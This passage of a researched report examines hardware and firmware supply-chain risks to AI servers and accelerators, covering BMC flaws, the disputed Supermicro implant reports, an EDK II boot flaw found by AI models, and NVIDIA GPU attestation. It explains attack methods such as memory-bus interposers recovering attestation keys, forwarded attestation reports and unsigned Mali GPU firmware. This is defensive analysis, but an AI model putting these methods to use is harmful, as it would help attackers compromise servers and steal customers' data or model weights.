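Components can also endanger the BMC. The controller requests descriptive data from the power supplies, network cards and GPUs on its management bus, and according to Moore it trusts any device connected there. He found that false lengths in a component's reply could corrupt the BMC's memory, and he names counterfeit parts and second-hand expansion boards as possible sources. One bad card could therefore compromise a genuine server. No published case shows this happening outside a laboratory.

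### Bloomberg and Supermicro

In October 2018, Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese agents had added a chip about the size of a grain of rice to Supermicro motherboards during manufacture. According to the article, the chip gave outsiders access to the servers and had reached almost 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon. Bloomberg cited 17 people, nearly all anonymous, including government officials and insiders at Apple and Amazon.

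Apple, Amazon and Supermicro denied Bloomberg's story in unusual detail. Apple told Congress it had found no malicious chips. It suggested that Bloomberg's sources might have confused the matter with a 2016 incident, in which Apple found an infected driver on one Supermicro server in a laboratory and concluded that the infection was accidental. The US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said they had no reason to doubt the companies. An outside firm hired by Supermicro tested old and new motherboards and found no malicious hardware. Joe Fitzpatrick, one of the few experts Bloomberg named, said he had explained how such an implant could work in theory and was uneasy that the article described much the same thing.

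Bloomberg stood by its report and published a follow-up in February 2021, citing more than 50 people. It wrote that in 2010 the Pentagon had found thousands of its servers sending information about military networks to China because of code hidden in their start-up firmware. It also named executives who said US officials had briefed them about added chips on Supermicro boards. Supermicro called the article a collection of inaccurate allegations and said no government agency had ever told it of such an investigation.

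The executives' accounts are better evidence than anonymous quotations, but they are still second-hand. The original story implied that there were many altered boards, but in eight years nobody has produced one for outsiders to examine. The companies have a commercial motive to deny a compromise, but a false statement to Congress or investors would expose them to serious legal trouble, and the two governments did not share that motive.

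The technique is plausible. In December 2018, the researcher Trammell Hudson demonstrated a small device that sat between a Supermicro BMC and its flash chip and changed the firmware as it passed. The fake Cisco switches, which were manufactured for sale, used a similar principle. The Bloomberg reports therefore describe an attack that a capable state could carry out, but they do not establish that any state did. The 2026 smuggling case against people connected with Supermicro is irrelevant here because it concerns where genuine servers went.

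### China's questions about the H20

NVIDIA designed the H20, a less powerful relative of the H100, to comply with US export limits for China. On 31 July 2025, shortly after the US government had agreed to let sales resume, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned NVIDIA to explain "backdoor" risks in the chip. The regulator cited US lawmakers' calls for compulsory location tracking in exported chips. It also said American AI experts had described NVIDIA's tracking and remote shutdown technology as mature.

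NVIDIA replied that its chips have no backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. A few days later its chief security officer, David Reber, published a longer response titled *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* He argued that a hidden control would be a gift to hackers, and that a phone's "find my device" feature is a poor comparison because the phone's owner chooses to use it. The company later developed software that can estimate a GPU's location, and customers can choose whether to install it.

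The Chinese regulator published no technical evidence, such as a suspicious circuit, a piece of firmware or a record of unexplained network traffic. It relied on proposals by American politicians, but a bill to require tracking in chips is not evidence that the H20 already had it. China also had other reasons to discourage purchases of the H20, including its wish to build up domestic chipmakers. The allegation remains unsupported, but customers cannot easily check NVIDIA's denial because outsiders cannot read the full chip design and much of the firmware is closed.

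### Trackers in server shipments

On 13 August 2025, two weeks after China summoned NVIDIA, Reuters reported that US authorities had secretly placed location trackers in some shipments of advanced chips to catch illegal diversion to China. Two people with direct knowledge said the authorities tracked only selected shipments under investigation. Five other people, who work in the server trade, said they knew of trackers in shipments of Dell and Supermicro servers. One source described a 2024 case in which trackers about the size of a smartphone were on the shipping boxes and smaller ones were hidden in the packaging and inside the servers.

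Dell said it was unaware of any government programme to put trackers in its products, and the agencies concerned declined to comment or did not reply. The report relies on anonymous sources, but they came from different parts of the trade and gave consistent accounts. Court papers from an export case that month also lend the report some support, as they describe one suspected smuggler telling another to check servers for trackers.

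A tracker that reports its own position does not alter firmware or read a server's data, but anyone who can hide one inside a server during shipping has enough access to install something that does. The US government has used this kind of access to tamper with network equipment. A leaked National Security Agency document from 2010, which the journalist Glenn Greenwald published in 2014, describes how agency staff intercepted equipment on its way to foreign targets, installed implants and sent the packages on. Accompanying photographs appear to show staff opening a Cisco box. This remains the strongest public evidence that a state has tampered with network hardware before delivery. The document concerns chosen targets and does not mention accelerators.

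### A BMC flaw that attackers used

Surveys of deployed machines measure how many servers an intruder could get into. This exposure matters because of flaws like one in MegaRAC, AMI's BMC software, which could give an attacker who reached the BMC over the network full administrative control without a password. Eclypsium, which sells firmware security, disclosed the flaw in March 2025, according to its *A Historic First*. The US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) lists it as CVE-2024-54085, affecting version 12 before the corrected release 12.7 and version 13 before 13.5.

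On 25 June 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used, and gave federal agencies until 16 July to deal with it. It was the first BMC flaw in the catalogue. CISA requires reliable evidence of an attack before it lists a flaw, so the exploitation is well supported. But CISA did not name the victims, identify the attackers or say how many servers the attackers reached.

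Eclypsium says attackers could use the flaw to alter UEFI firmware, force endless restarts or set voltages that permanently damage hardware. It also warns that a BMC compromise could be an existential threat to a company in the middle of an expensive training run. The technical consequences are possible, but the warning about AI companies is partly a sales argument, and Eclypsium gives no example of attackers entering an AI cluster through this flaw.

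### Firmware left behind for the next customer

Cloud providers rent whole physical machines, called bare-metal servers, to one customer after another. In 2019 Eclypsium tested whether altered BMC firmware could survive the change of customer, and called the problem Cloudborne.

The researchers rented a bare-metal server from IBM's SoftLayer cloud and noted its serial number. They made a harmless change to its BMC firmware, added a BMC user account and returned the server. Later they rented machines until they received the same one. IBM's cleaning process had removed the extra account but not the altered firmware, so an attacker could have left malicious firmware on the server in the same way.

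IBM rated the problem as low in severity but said it would rewrite the BMC firmware on every server between customers, even where the reported version was already up to date, and would clear the logs and change the passwords. The experiment proved a weakness at one provider in 2019 but found no attack on a real customer, and other providers may never have had the problem. Moore notes that bare-metal providers now disable the internal channel through which a customer's operating system could reconfigure the BMC.

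Many companies rent GPU servers in the same way, so their supply chain includes the previous customer as well as the factory and the freight company. That customer may have had weeks of undisturbed access to the machine.

### Counting exposed BMCs

Operators are supposed to keep BMCs on a private management network, but many do not. runZero found about 86,000 BMCs exposed to the internet in 2026, and 54% of them had at least one of the flaws Moore had found, according to TechRadar's *Buggy microcontrollers making up some of the world's most important servers*. Some of this exposure is probably accidental. A BMC can share a network socket with the server it manages, so an operator who connects the server to the internet may unknowingly connect the BMC too.

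To count them, Moore first searched Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, for signs of remote-management equipment, such as login page titles and the names on security certificates. This gave him 170,869 addresses. His scanner then contacted each address and compared the replies with 148 rules for recognising products. It got answers from 126,151.

The scanner identified 27,796 of these, more than a fifth, as honeypots, which are decoys that researchers set up to attract and study attackers. It relied on signs such as an implausible number of open services, and did not test these devices further. The slides give 83,659 BMCs in one place and 82,455 in another, both slightly below the figure in the press. The differences may come from separate runs of the scan. The total omits any device that Shodan missed or that the scanner's rules mistook for a honeypot.

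Moore also examined an anonymised sample of devices inside company networks. The slides compare the two groups:

| | Public internet | Company networks |
|---|---|---|
| Remote-management devices and decoys | 125,430 | 130,448 |
| BMCs among them | 82,455 | 130,430 |
| Open to attack without a password, by flaws already known | 2,481 (2.0%) | 10,776 (8.3%) |
| The same, with Moore's new flaws included | 28,785 (22.9%) | 38,119 (29.2%) |
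| Gave out a password hash to a stranger | 23,288 (18.6%) | 61,817 (47.4%) |

The internet percentages include decoys in the total, while the company networks had none. Without the decoys, the 22.9% rises to roughly 29%, almost the same as the share on company networks. By this measure, real machines exposed to the internet are no better protected than those kept on internal networks.

The size of the increase depends on what counts as an easy attack. In Moore's companion slides for the DEF CON conference, also called *Lights Out*, the figures include weak and default passwords, and the vulnerable share on the internet rises from 8% to 21% instead of from 2% to 23%. The later figures are similar, but the new flaws look much less important when the starting figure is 8%.

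The last row of the table concerns a weakness that researchers published in 2013. IPMI, an old protocol for managing servers, requires a BMC to send a value derived from the account's password before the client has proved its identity. An attacker can guess passwords on another computer until one produces the same value. Makers cannot fix this without abandoning that part of the protocol.

Factory passwords make guessing easier. Moore found 694 HPE controllers in 84 organisations that still used the factory password printed on the server's label, and 669 of them were iLO 4 models. Anyone who handles a server on its way to the buyer can read that label, and Moore found legible labels in photographs on resale listings.

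runZero's *Lights Out BMC Research* names products from HPE, Dell, Supermicro, AMI and others as affected, as well as OpenBMC, open-source firmware that several makers have adopted. The company is withholding many technical details until the makers have had time to fix the flaws, so outsiders cannot yet check all the results. It also sells software for finding exposed devices and has an interest in large numbers. Moore did publish his scanner, however, which will let other researchers repeat much of the count.

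The scans provide little information about AI data centres in particular, because neither survey separates AI servers from the rest. Moore does list NVIDIA among the companies that use OpenBMC, and he tested NVIDIA's BlueField-3, a network card with its own BMC that many AI servers contain. A large AI company probably isolates its management network better than the average owner of an old HPE server, but a small firm that rents out second-hand GPU machines may not. All the figures count flaws, not break-ins or altered firmware.

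### The flaw in EDK II

EDK II is open-source code on which most hardware makers base their UEFI firmware. On 22 October 2026, TianoCore, the project that maintains it, disclosed a flaw in the part that lets a server load its operating system over the network. Operators often start servers this way when they set up many at once. The Hacker News' *Google and Anthropic AI Found an 18-Year-Old UEFI Flaw* (2026) traces the mistake to April 2008. TianoCore numbered the flaw CVE-2026-97631 and rated its severity 9.5 out of 10.

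An attacker on the same network can send a server that is starting up an error message too long for the space the firmware has reserved for it. The excess overwrites neighbouring memory. At the least, the server crashes and fails to start. An attacker who knows the exact firmware version can also run code before the operating system loads. In Google's laboratory test, researchers used the flaw to disable the firmware's signature checks, and the server started an unsigned operating system while still reporting that secure boot was on.

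The attack needs no password, but it works only while a server is booting over the network. It must also be tailored to the target's hardware, as Harper (2026) explains in *Critical UEFI Flaw Exposes Millions Of Servers To Hijacking Threat*. These limits protect most office computers better than they protect an AI cluster, which may contain thousands of identical servers with the same firmware version. An attack prepared for one of those servers would suit them all, but the attacker would still need access to the network they boot from.

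The flaw went unnoticed while maintainers revised the code four times, security auditors reviewed it, and automated tools tested it with malformed data, according to *Anthropic's AI Found an 18-Year-Old Critical Flaw Hiding in Server Firmware* (Faisal, 2026). In January 2024, other researchers disclosed nine flaws in the same package but missed this one. By then, the package had lacked a designated maintainer for about six months, and in February 2026 TianoCore ranked it as its most urgent unmaintained code.

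According to ThreatRoundup's *Google and Anthropic AI Both Found the 18-Year-Old UEFI Boot Bug* (2026), nobody had reported an attack using the UEFI boot flaw by 2 December 2026, and CISA had not added it to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities. But exploit code had reportedly appeared in three public repositories. Two companies found the flaw independently and one built a working attack, so its existence is not in doubt. A server shipped before its maker released the fix will arrive with the flaw even if nobody has tampered with it.

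### How AI changes the balance

Google's firmware security team found the EDK II flaw in May 2026 using a system built on its Gemini models. The system filters out duplicates and checks whether an attacker could reach the faulty code before an engineer looks at it. An unreleased Anthropic model found the same flaw in early September by reading the source code alone. It also wrote a fix, tests and rules for detecting attacks, all of which Anthropic's researchers checked before sending the fix to the maintainers.

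Two companies independently found a mistake that people had missed for 18 years, and they did so within about four months of each other. A state agency with a comparable model could have found it too, and would have had no reason to tell anyone. 商傳媒's *Anthropic 未發布 AI 抓出伺服器 18 年重大漏洞* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, relays Anthropic's warning that such parallel discoveries will become more common.

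Finding flaws in firmware no longer requires an unreleased model. Moore used a range of commercial and openly available models to analyze 282 versions of firmware from 40 makers. In about a month, the work used 38 billion tokens, the units in which models process text, and produced 123 confirmed flaws, 23 of them critical or high in severity. He also gave eight models the same piece of HPE firmware, in which he was tracking 12 possible weaknesses. All eight reported six of them, but the two hardest were each found by only one model. Most of the leads from the wider project proved wrong, so he still had to test them on emulated or real servers. A criminal group would also have to test its leads, but it would need only one working flaw.

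Repairs are much slower. TianoCore's maintainers merged the EDK II fix on 15 October, and HPE's corrected firmware is dated 11 to 13 November, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Google and Anthropic AI models find 18-year-old EDK II flaw* (2026). That is almost four weeks after the merge and about six months after Google's discovery, and HPE was among the makers that had released a fix. A fix has to pass from the open-source project to chip companies, firmware developers and server makers before an operator can install it. Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026) warns that the fix could take months to reach deployed machines. Meanwhile, anyone can compare the old and new source code to find the mistake, and AI speeds up that comparison too.

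For now, this gives attackers an advantage in firmware that they may not have in software that updates itself. Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026) describes critical flaws that the company's unreleased model found in browsers and operating systems. Browser makers can send a fix to most users within days, but AI cluster operators have to wait for the server maker's fix, test the new firmware and interrupt paid work to install it. In a podcast about Moore's findings, Eclypsium argued that attackers increasingly look for "dusty corners" that defenders barely monitor.

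The longer-term effect could favour defenders, because fixing a flaw in shared code removes it from every later product that uses that code. Google and Anthropic coordinated their work on the EDK II flaw through Akrites, an organisation set up in 2026 with the Linux Foundation to handle the growing number of flaws that AI finds. But makers no longer update many older servers, so flaws in those servers will remain, even after resale.

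AI review of source code is much less useful against deliberate tampering. It can find mistakes in the code that a maker publishes, but an implant on one server's flash chip does not appear in that code. To find the implant, someone has to read the firmware from that server without relying on the suspect firmware itself, then compare it with a trustworthy copy.

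## Cryptographic attestation: how a GPU proves its identity, and attacks on the proof

A technician can check a GPU for altered firmware by reading its flash memory from outside, but this is impractical for thousands of cards. With attestation, which is faster, the GPU measures its own firmware and signs the measurements with a key that depends on a secret in the silicon. A buyer can then check the firmware and the chip's origin together.

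NVIDIA developed GPU attestation for confidential computing, which aims to keep a customer's data secret even from the company that runs the server. The customer's software runs in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area whose memory the processor encrypts and the host's operating system cannot read. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect whole virtual machines this way, and NVIDIA extended the protection to GPUs with its Hopper generation, which includes the H100. Customers need to check that a GPU is genuine before sending it secrets, and buyers of second-hand cards can use the same check.

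### NVIDIA's procedure, step by step

NVIDIA publishes only an outline of what happens inside the chip. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) pieced together much of the rest in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* by intercepting messages between an H100 and its driver and comparing them with NVIDIA's patents.

During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a different device identity key into each chip's fuses, microscopic links that can change only once. After that, only a security processor inside the GPU can read the key. When the GPU starts, it combines the fused key with measurements of its firmware to produce a second key, the attestation key, which it uses to sign reports. Different firmware produces a different attestation key, so malicious firmware cannot simply reuse the genuine version's key.

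A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular device or organisation. Five certificates link the GPU to NVIDIA. The device identity key signs the attestation certificate, and an NVIDIA authority called the provisioner signs the device identity certificate. The other three, higher in the chain, are the provisioner's certificate, a model certificate and NVIDIA's root certificate. The verifier has to accept the root certificate on trust.

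The check then runs as follows:

1. The verifier, a program in the customer's protected virtual machine, collects two certificates from the GPU and three from the driver. It replaces the root certificate with its own copy, because a malicious driver could supply a false one, and checks the signatures up the chain.
2. It asks an NVIDIA server whether the company has revoked any of the certificates, for instance because a key has leaked.
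3. It sends the GPU a random number, called a nonce. The GPU returns a signed report containing the nonce, 64 measurement records and details that identify its firmware and driver versions.
4. It downloads NVIDIA's signed lists of reference values for those versions and compares them with the measurements.
5. If everything matches, the user can allow the GPU to accept work.

Let *n* be the nonce, *m*ᵢ the measurement in record *i*, and *G*ᵢ the set of values that NVIDIA allows for that record. The verifier accepts the report only if the signature is valid, the returned nonce equals *n*, and *m*ᵢ belongs to *G*ᵢ for every record in use. The nonce prevents a dishonest seller from passing the check by replaying a report recorded earlier from a genuine H100.

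#### What the measurements cover

The "driver" measurements in an NVIDIA GPU's attestation report cover the firmware that the driver loads onto the GPU, not the driver itself, according to the reply in the NVIDIA forum thread *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?* The developer who asked had modified the kernel driver, the software through which the operating system controls the GPU, and found that the measurements still matched. The report also covers the VBIOS and the fuses. A customer who wants to check the driver has to rely on the CPU's attestation of the virtual machine.

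NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists about 30 more detailed results that the verifier returns, including the hardware model, whether secure boot is on, and whether the chip's debugging functions are enabled. If they are enabled on a card sold as new, that would need an explanation, because they can give access to parts of the chip that are normally closed.

A GPU can fail the check without having been tampered with. NVIDIA repairs some Hopper GPUs by permanently switching off faulty memory channels through the fuses, which changes the measurements. NVIDIA warns in an advisory that drivers before version r550.127.05 do not recognise the change and may reject a genuine GPU. Newer drivers accept the change. A mismatch on an old driver might alert a buyer to a repair the seller had not mentioned.

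According to NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview*, users can compare the values on their own machine or send the evidence to NVIDIA's remote service, which returns a signed result. Both methods depend on NVIDIA. Intel's attestation service can use a local verifier for NVIDIA GPUs, but Intel notes that this verifier still needs NVIDIA's reference values and revocation data. Attestation can therefore expose a counterfeiter but not misconduct by the maker. For example, it could not have settled China's questions about the H20, because firmware with a hidden function would still match NVIDIA's reference values if NVIDIA had signed it.

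### Which accelerators support attestation

In late 2024, attestation on NVIDIA GPUs was "effectively just Hopper", according to a reply in the forum thread *About SPDM and Attestation on NVIDIA GPUs apart from the H100 CC?*. The previous generation, Ampere, had only a proof of concept. The RTX 4090 belongs to neither generation, so attestation would not have helped buyers of the fake 4090s.

NVIDIA has since added newer generations. According to NVIDIA, its monitoring product, Fleet Intelligence, collects measurements from running GPUs and sends them to the remote service. Saturn Cloud's *NVIDIA Fleet Intelligence* notes that this works only on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, so H100 owners need NVIDIA's separate attestation tools.

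AMD advertises secure boot and attestation for its MI350 accelerators. The attestation uses DICE, an industry scheme that derives a device's keys from its firmware and a fixed secret. AMD's *Why Device Provenance Matters* describes another service, which provides signed records tracing a chip from design hand-off to finished silicon. These records could expose a chip that a factory made beyond AMD's order, because AMD would have no entry for it. They would not cover later events such as board assembly, shipping or resale.

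Google mostly rents out its TPUs, so it has the greatest need to check them. In its servers, a security chip called Titan measures the firmware at start-up. According to Google Cloud, the operating system gets access to the machine's credential only if the measurements meet Google's policy. A server that can use its credential has therefore passed the check, and nobody has to read a report. Google extended its security architecture to TPUs with the sixth generation, Trillium. Its Hot Chips slides on the next generation, Ironwood, list a root of trust built into the chip (Google, 2025), and ServeTheHome reports that Ironwood also has secure boot and protected debugging.

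Organisations other than the chipmaker can certify a device. An Open Compute Project specification, with contributors from AMD, NVIDIA, Google and Broadcom, covers how the owner of a root key issues identity certificates to devices and how those certificates are later deactivated. A data-centre operator could use such a system to certify each accelerator on arrival. A card swapped in later would lack the operator's certificate, even if it was genuine and the same model.

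### The two doubtful H100 cards

In a thread titled *GPU authenticity* on NVIDIA's forum, a buyer asked about two second-hand H100s. NVIDIA sells the H100 as a PCIe card, which fits an ordinary server slot, and as an SXM5 module, which needs a special board. The buyer had PCIe cards, but they reported the SXM5 version's device ID, 0x2330, instead of the 0x2331 given in the documentation. Each card also had a "warranty void if removed" sticker over a screw, which the buyer had not seen in pictures of other H100s. Otherwise the cards looked fine.

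The operating system uses the device ID to identify a card and choose a driver. A counterfeiter may be able to change the ID, so it is weak proof of origin, but the mismatch was a useful clue. Someone could have moved an SXM5 chip onto a PCIe board, or loaded firmware meant for the other version. The stickers suggested that a repairer or reseller had handled the cards, but they could not show what that person had done, and anyone can buy such stickers for pennies.

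The reply recommended attestation. The buyer would have to switch the GPU to confidential-computing mode, use an Intel or AMD processor with TDX or SEV enabled, install software to run a protected virtual machine, and run NVIDIA's attestation tools. A cheaper chip with false markings would fail attestation because it has no key that NVIDIA has certified.

Few people who buy one or two cards have this equipment. Ordinary desktop processors do not support TDX or SEV-SNP, so the buyer would need a suitable server and the skill to configure it. A dealer who sells many H100s could spread that cost over all of them and let each buyer watch the test. A printed result from an earlier test would be much less convincing, because the buyer could not tell which card had produced it.

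Passing attestation would not fully answer the buyer's question. According to the reply, an SXM5 chip that someone had desoldered and made to work on a PCIe card would still pass, because the identity key moves with the chip. The device ID was therefore a better clue to this kind of rebuilding, although it is easier to falsify. The VBIOS reference file might provide another clue, since NVIDIA issues one for each product and firmware release, as shown in examples collected by the IETF, an internet standards body. The buyer could also count the chip's active processor clusters, since the SXM5 version has 132 and the PCIe version has 114.

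### What a pass leaves open

NVIDIA describes attestation as cryptographic proof that GPU hardware is genuine and runs authentic NVIDIA firmware. A passing result is strong evidence of both, but it reveals little about the card's history or the parts around the chip.

| Problem | Would attestation reveal it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper chip sold as an H100 | Yes | It has no certified H100 key |
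| Altered GPU firmware | Normally | The signature or the measurements would not match |
| Used chip sold as new | No | The identity key is the same after years of use |
| Chip with repaired memory | Not on current drivers | NVIDIA accepts its own repairs as valid |
| Inferior regulators or cooler | No | The measurements do not cover them |
| Circuits altered before manufacture | No | The chip still receives a genuine key |
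| Signed firmware with an unknown flaw | No | The measurements match NVIDIA's values |
| Impostor with a copied identity key | Not until NVIDIA revokes the certificate | The signatures are valid |

Attestation helps with known flaws in signed firmware. It identifies the version a GPU is running, so an operator can refuse any version with a published flaw. But the root of trust also runs firmware, which can have its own flaws. *Mjolnir* (2026) uses AI agents to search for them in several open projects, including Caliptra, a shared design for roots of trust inside chips. Flaws in the root of trust are especially serious because an attacker might use one to make a device attest that unauthorised firmware is genuine.

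The damage from a stolen key depends on which key it is. A thief with one GPU's identity key could imitate that GPU, and NVIDIA could respond by revoking its certificate. A counterfeiter with the provisioner's key could certify any number of fake GPUs. A thief with NVIDIA's firmware-signing key could make malicious firmware pass secure boot on every GPU that trusts the key. Unless the thief could also sign false reference files, attestation might still catch that firmware, because its measurements would differ from the reference values.

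*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that extracts the seed from which AMD derives the attestation keys of an EPYC Milan server processor. The researchers exploited a weakness in firmware decryption to run their own code on the chip's security processor, and weak access controls on the fuses then let them read the seed. Someone with the seed could sign a false report that an outdated processor is fully updated. A dishonest owner could also extract it before selling the server and imitate the machine afterwards. The attack was on a CPU, and nobody has published a comparable theft from an H100 GPU.

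### Testing data protection on the H100

Gu and colleagues, of IBM Research and Ohio State University, also tested whether data stays protected as it moves between the CPU and the GPU. They used a server with two AMD EPYC processors and eight H100s, but tested one GPU at a time because their platform did not support several in confidential mode. They assumed an attacker who controls the host's operating system and BMC and can rewrite the VBIOS. As in NVIDIA's threat model, the attacker could not cut open the GPU package to reach the memory inside.

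In one experiment, a program read all 4,194,304 positions in the window through which the host controls the GPU. The share that returned non-zero values was 7.94% with confidential mode off and 0.02%, or 1,042 positions, with it on. NVIDIA's firewall therefore hides nearly everything from the host, but outsiders do not know what most of the remaining positions do or why they need to stay open.

The researchers also added monitoring code to NVIDIA's open-source drivers and followed data along six routes:

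- Commands to the GPU's control processor were encrypted, but much of the accompanying information was not. An attacker could see when the GPU handled commands and could perhaps repeat, reorder or drop them.
- In 4,394 recorded memory transfers, the largest took noticeably longer, which could reveal the size of a transfer.
- Error reports were encrypted, and the only leak was a counter that shows when a new error occurs. The researchers rated the risk as low.
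- In the system that lets the CPU and GPU share memory addresses, part of the command queue was unprotected. An attacker might redirect the GPU to malicious commands, although a signature check could still block them.
- When the GPU erased memory, an attacker could watch the operation and might tamper with the signal that it had finished.
- The researchers could not assess the route that carries users' data and model weights, because NVIDIA's CUDA software is closed.

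The researchers did not extract a model's weights or forge a GPU's identity, and they reported their findings to NVIDIA. The leaks matter mainly to customers who use GPUs on someone else's server. The missing evidence about CUDA matters more than most of the flaws they found, because the data on that route is what thieves want most. The tests used drivers from the 550 and 570 series, and NVIDIA may have changed some of this behaviour since.

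### TEE.fail and the borrowed report

An H100's report reaches a remote customer through software running on the server's CPU, so the customer also needs the CPU's own attestation to prove that this software is protected. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues) showed that someone with access to the server could forge the CPU's attestation and combine it with a genuine GPU report from elsewhere.

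The researchers built an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its socket and lets an attacker record the traffic. They used second-hand equipment, tweezers and simple soldering irons, and spent less than $1,000. Earlier work had put the cost of such a set-up at about $170,000.

The traffic is encrypted, but while the encryption key stays the same, writing the same data *x* to the same address *a* always produces the same ciphertext *E*(*a*, *x*). An observer can therefore recognise repeated data without being able to read it. When Intel's software signs a report, it looks up entries in a table, and a secret number determines which ones. The researchers recorded the ciphertext of each entry as the software filled the table, then recognised the entries it looked up. From a single signature, they recovered the key the machine uses to prove its identity to Intel's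 attestation system.

The attacker also has to control the operating system to place the right data in the monitored memory module. A cloud provider already has this control. The researchers took the key from a machine that Intel's system rated as fully updated and trustworthy, which let them sign reports for unprotected software. They also extracted other signing keys from a protected virtual machine on a recent AMD processor, despite a feature AMD had added to counter an earlier version of the attack.

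An attacker can present a valid attestation from a GPU in another computer as their own, without stealing a key from an NVIDIA GPU. A nonce does not prevent this, because the attacker can forward it to the other GPU and return a fresh signature. In one demonstration, a chat interface for a language model passed NVIDIA's attestation while running without any of the promised protection.

#### The chipmakers' response

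Intel and AMD both declined to treat the attack as a flaw in their products. Intel's notice *TEE.fail* (28 October 2025) confirmed that such physical attacks remain outside the scope of its protections. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) said the company plans no fix for the same reason. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, objected that physical access is exactly the threat these products should address.

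The makers had stated the limit in earlier technical documents, so they did not break a promise. But people often choose confidential computing because they do not want to trust the server's owner, who can open the case. Schneier's objection is therefore a good one against anyone who sells the technology as protection from the cloud provider. It is weaker when the customer trusts the provider's building and staff and is worried about other tenants.

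Intel told the researchers that an update could not fix the encryption in current processors. Its older technology for PCs avoided the problem by varying the encryption each time, but it protected only about half a gigabyte of memory, while servers need a terabyte or more. *TEE Anchor* (2026) argues that waiting for a robust hardware fix is unrealistic for now, and proposes that the organisation hosting a server also vouch for it.

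*Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) places NVIDIA's report inside the report that the Intel processor signs, so the customer receives a single proof. This makes it harder to mix reports from different machines, as long as the Intel key stays secret. An attacker who has extracted that key can sign false reports, including ones that contain an NVIDIA report from another machine.

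#### Remote tenants and buyers

A buyer who has the card can make sure that the attestation report doesn't come from a different GPU. The buyer can install the card in a server with clean software and disconnect the network while the GPU signs a new nonce, so that no GPU elsewhere can answer. A second computer can then fetch NVIDIA's reference values and revocation data to check the evidence.

A tenant sees only messages that arrive over the network, and the provider controls everything at the other end. A dishonest provider could charge for confidential GPUs but run the work on unprotected ones, and read the tenant's data and model weights. The tenant needs evidence of who has physical control of the server. Chuang and colleagues suggest checking that the machine is in a secure cloud facility, or accepting only specific CPUs known to be in one. Either way, the tenant must still trust whoever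 vouches for the site.

Remote auditors have a similar problem. The dummy servers in the Supermicro case contained no working GPUs, so they could not have passed attestation on their own. But the smugglers could have forwarded an auditor's requests to the real servers in China, whose GPUs would have produced valid answers. Attestation can show that a particular GPU exists and that the other party can reach it, but not where it is.

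Someone who handled a server in a warehouse or repair shop before delivery could also use TEE.fail to extract the CPU's key, then remove the interposer and send the server on. The buyer would receive an unaltered machine, but the thief could imitate it elsewhere until Intel replaced or revoked the key. Nobody has reported such a case.

### Unsigned firmware in Mali GPUs

Attestation like NVIDIA's depends on the GPU rejecting unsigned firmware, but some GPUs will run it. Arm's Mali GPUs, which are common in phones and small computers, contain a microcontroller that schedules work and manages access to memory. In *FAARM*, Hasan (2025) describes how the operating system loads this microcontroller's firmware from a file without checking its signature. An H100 also receives some firmware from the host, but verifies NVIDIA's signature before running it.

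Other researchers had exploited the missing check in an attack called MOLE. An attacker who controls the operating system replaces the firmware and uses the microcontroller's privileges to access memory the system is supposed to protect. The attack copied data at more than 40 megabytes per second, fast enough to steal a four-gigabyte model in under two minutes. It could also change an AI model's results, for example making it misclassify an image, while the device appeared to work normally.

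Hasan's defence, FAARM, moves the check to the main processor's most privileged software layer. This layer verifies the maker's signature, rejects older versions, and locks the firmware in memory so an attacker cannot replace it after the check. In tests, FAARM blocked the altered firmware and took 1.34 milliseconds on average. However, Hasan ran the tests in software emulation on Google Colab, not on a real Mali GPU, so neither the speed nor the protection has been confirmed in hardware.

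Hasan suggests that the weakness also affects cloud accelerators, but the evidence comes from Mali GPUs. A buyer of other accelerators should ask whether every processor in the device checks its firmware, including small ones rarely listed in product descriptions. A maker can truthfully advertise secure boot for the main processor while leaving another one unprotected.

### If a signature algorithm becomes unsafe

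Secure boot and attestation both depend on attackers being unable to derive a private key from its public key. In elliptic-curve cryptography, the private key is a number *d* and the public key is a point *Q* = *dP*, where *P* is a known point on the curve. Computing *Q* from *d* is easy, but finding *d* from *Q* should be impractical. NVIDIA's network devices use elliptic-curve signatures for attestation, with the standard P-384 curve and the SHA-384 hash function, according to NVIDIA documentation (2025).

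A practical method of finding *d* would be as useful to an attacker as stealing every key of that type. Because NVIDIA has to publish its root public key for customers to check certificates, the attacker would not need to break into the company. Revoking the key would not help, because a replacement of the same type would be just as weak. A weak hash function could let an attacker make malicious firmware with the same hash as a genuine version and reuse the genuine signature.

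The best-known threat to elliptic-curve signatures is a large quantum computer, which could compute the private key *d* from the public key *Q*. The newer US post-quantum standards include signature algorithms designed to resist this attack.

If a maker had to change algorithms, it could replace much of the system remotely. It could sign its reference files with a new algorithm, issue new root and provisioner certificates, and update the verifier and revocation servers. The new signatures would be larger. A P-384 signature is 96 bytes, while one under ML-DSA-65, a post-quantum standard of similar strength, is 3,309 bytes. The extra size would be a minor inconvenience for a server but could be a problem for a small security processor with little memory.

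The permanent start-up code would be much harder to change. It contains a fixed public key, or a hash of one, and the instructions for checking the first piece of firmware. If it supports only the old algorithm, an update can add a better check later in the start-up process, but an attacker who can forge the old signature can replace the firmware that runs before that check. Some servers have a separate security chip that also checks the GPU's firmware, which could help if the chip supports the new algorithm. Otherwise the maker would have to replace the GPU or rely on keeping attackers away from it.

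Moving the identity key to a new algorithm is also difficult. New firmware might be able to derive a new type of key if the fuses contain a general-purpose secret, but not if the hardware can use that secret only with the old algorithm. The new key would also need a certificate, and the maker would have to be sure that the request came from a genuine GPU. The GPU would normally prove this with its old key, but an impostor could do the same once the old algorithm was broken.

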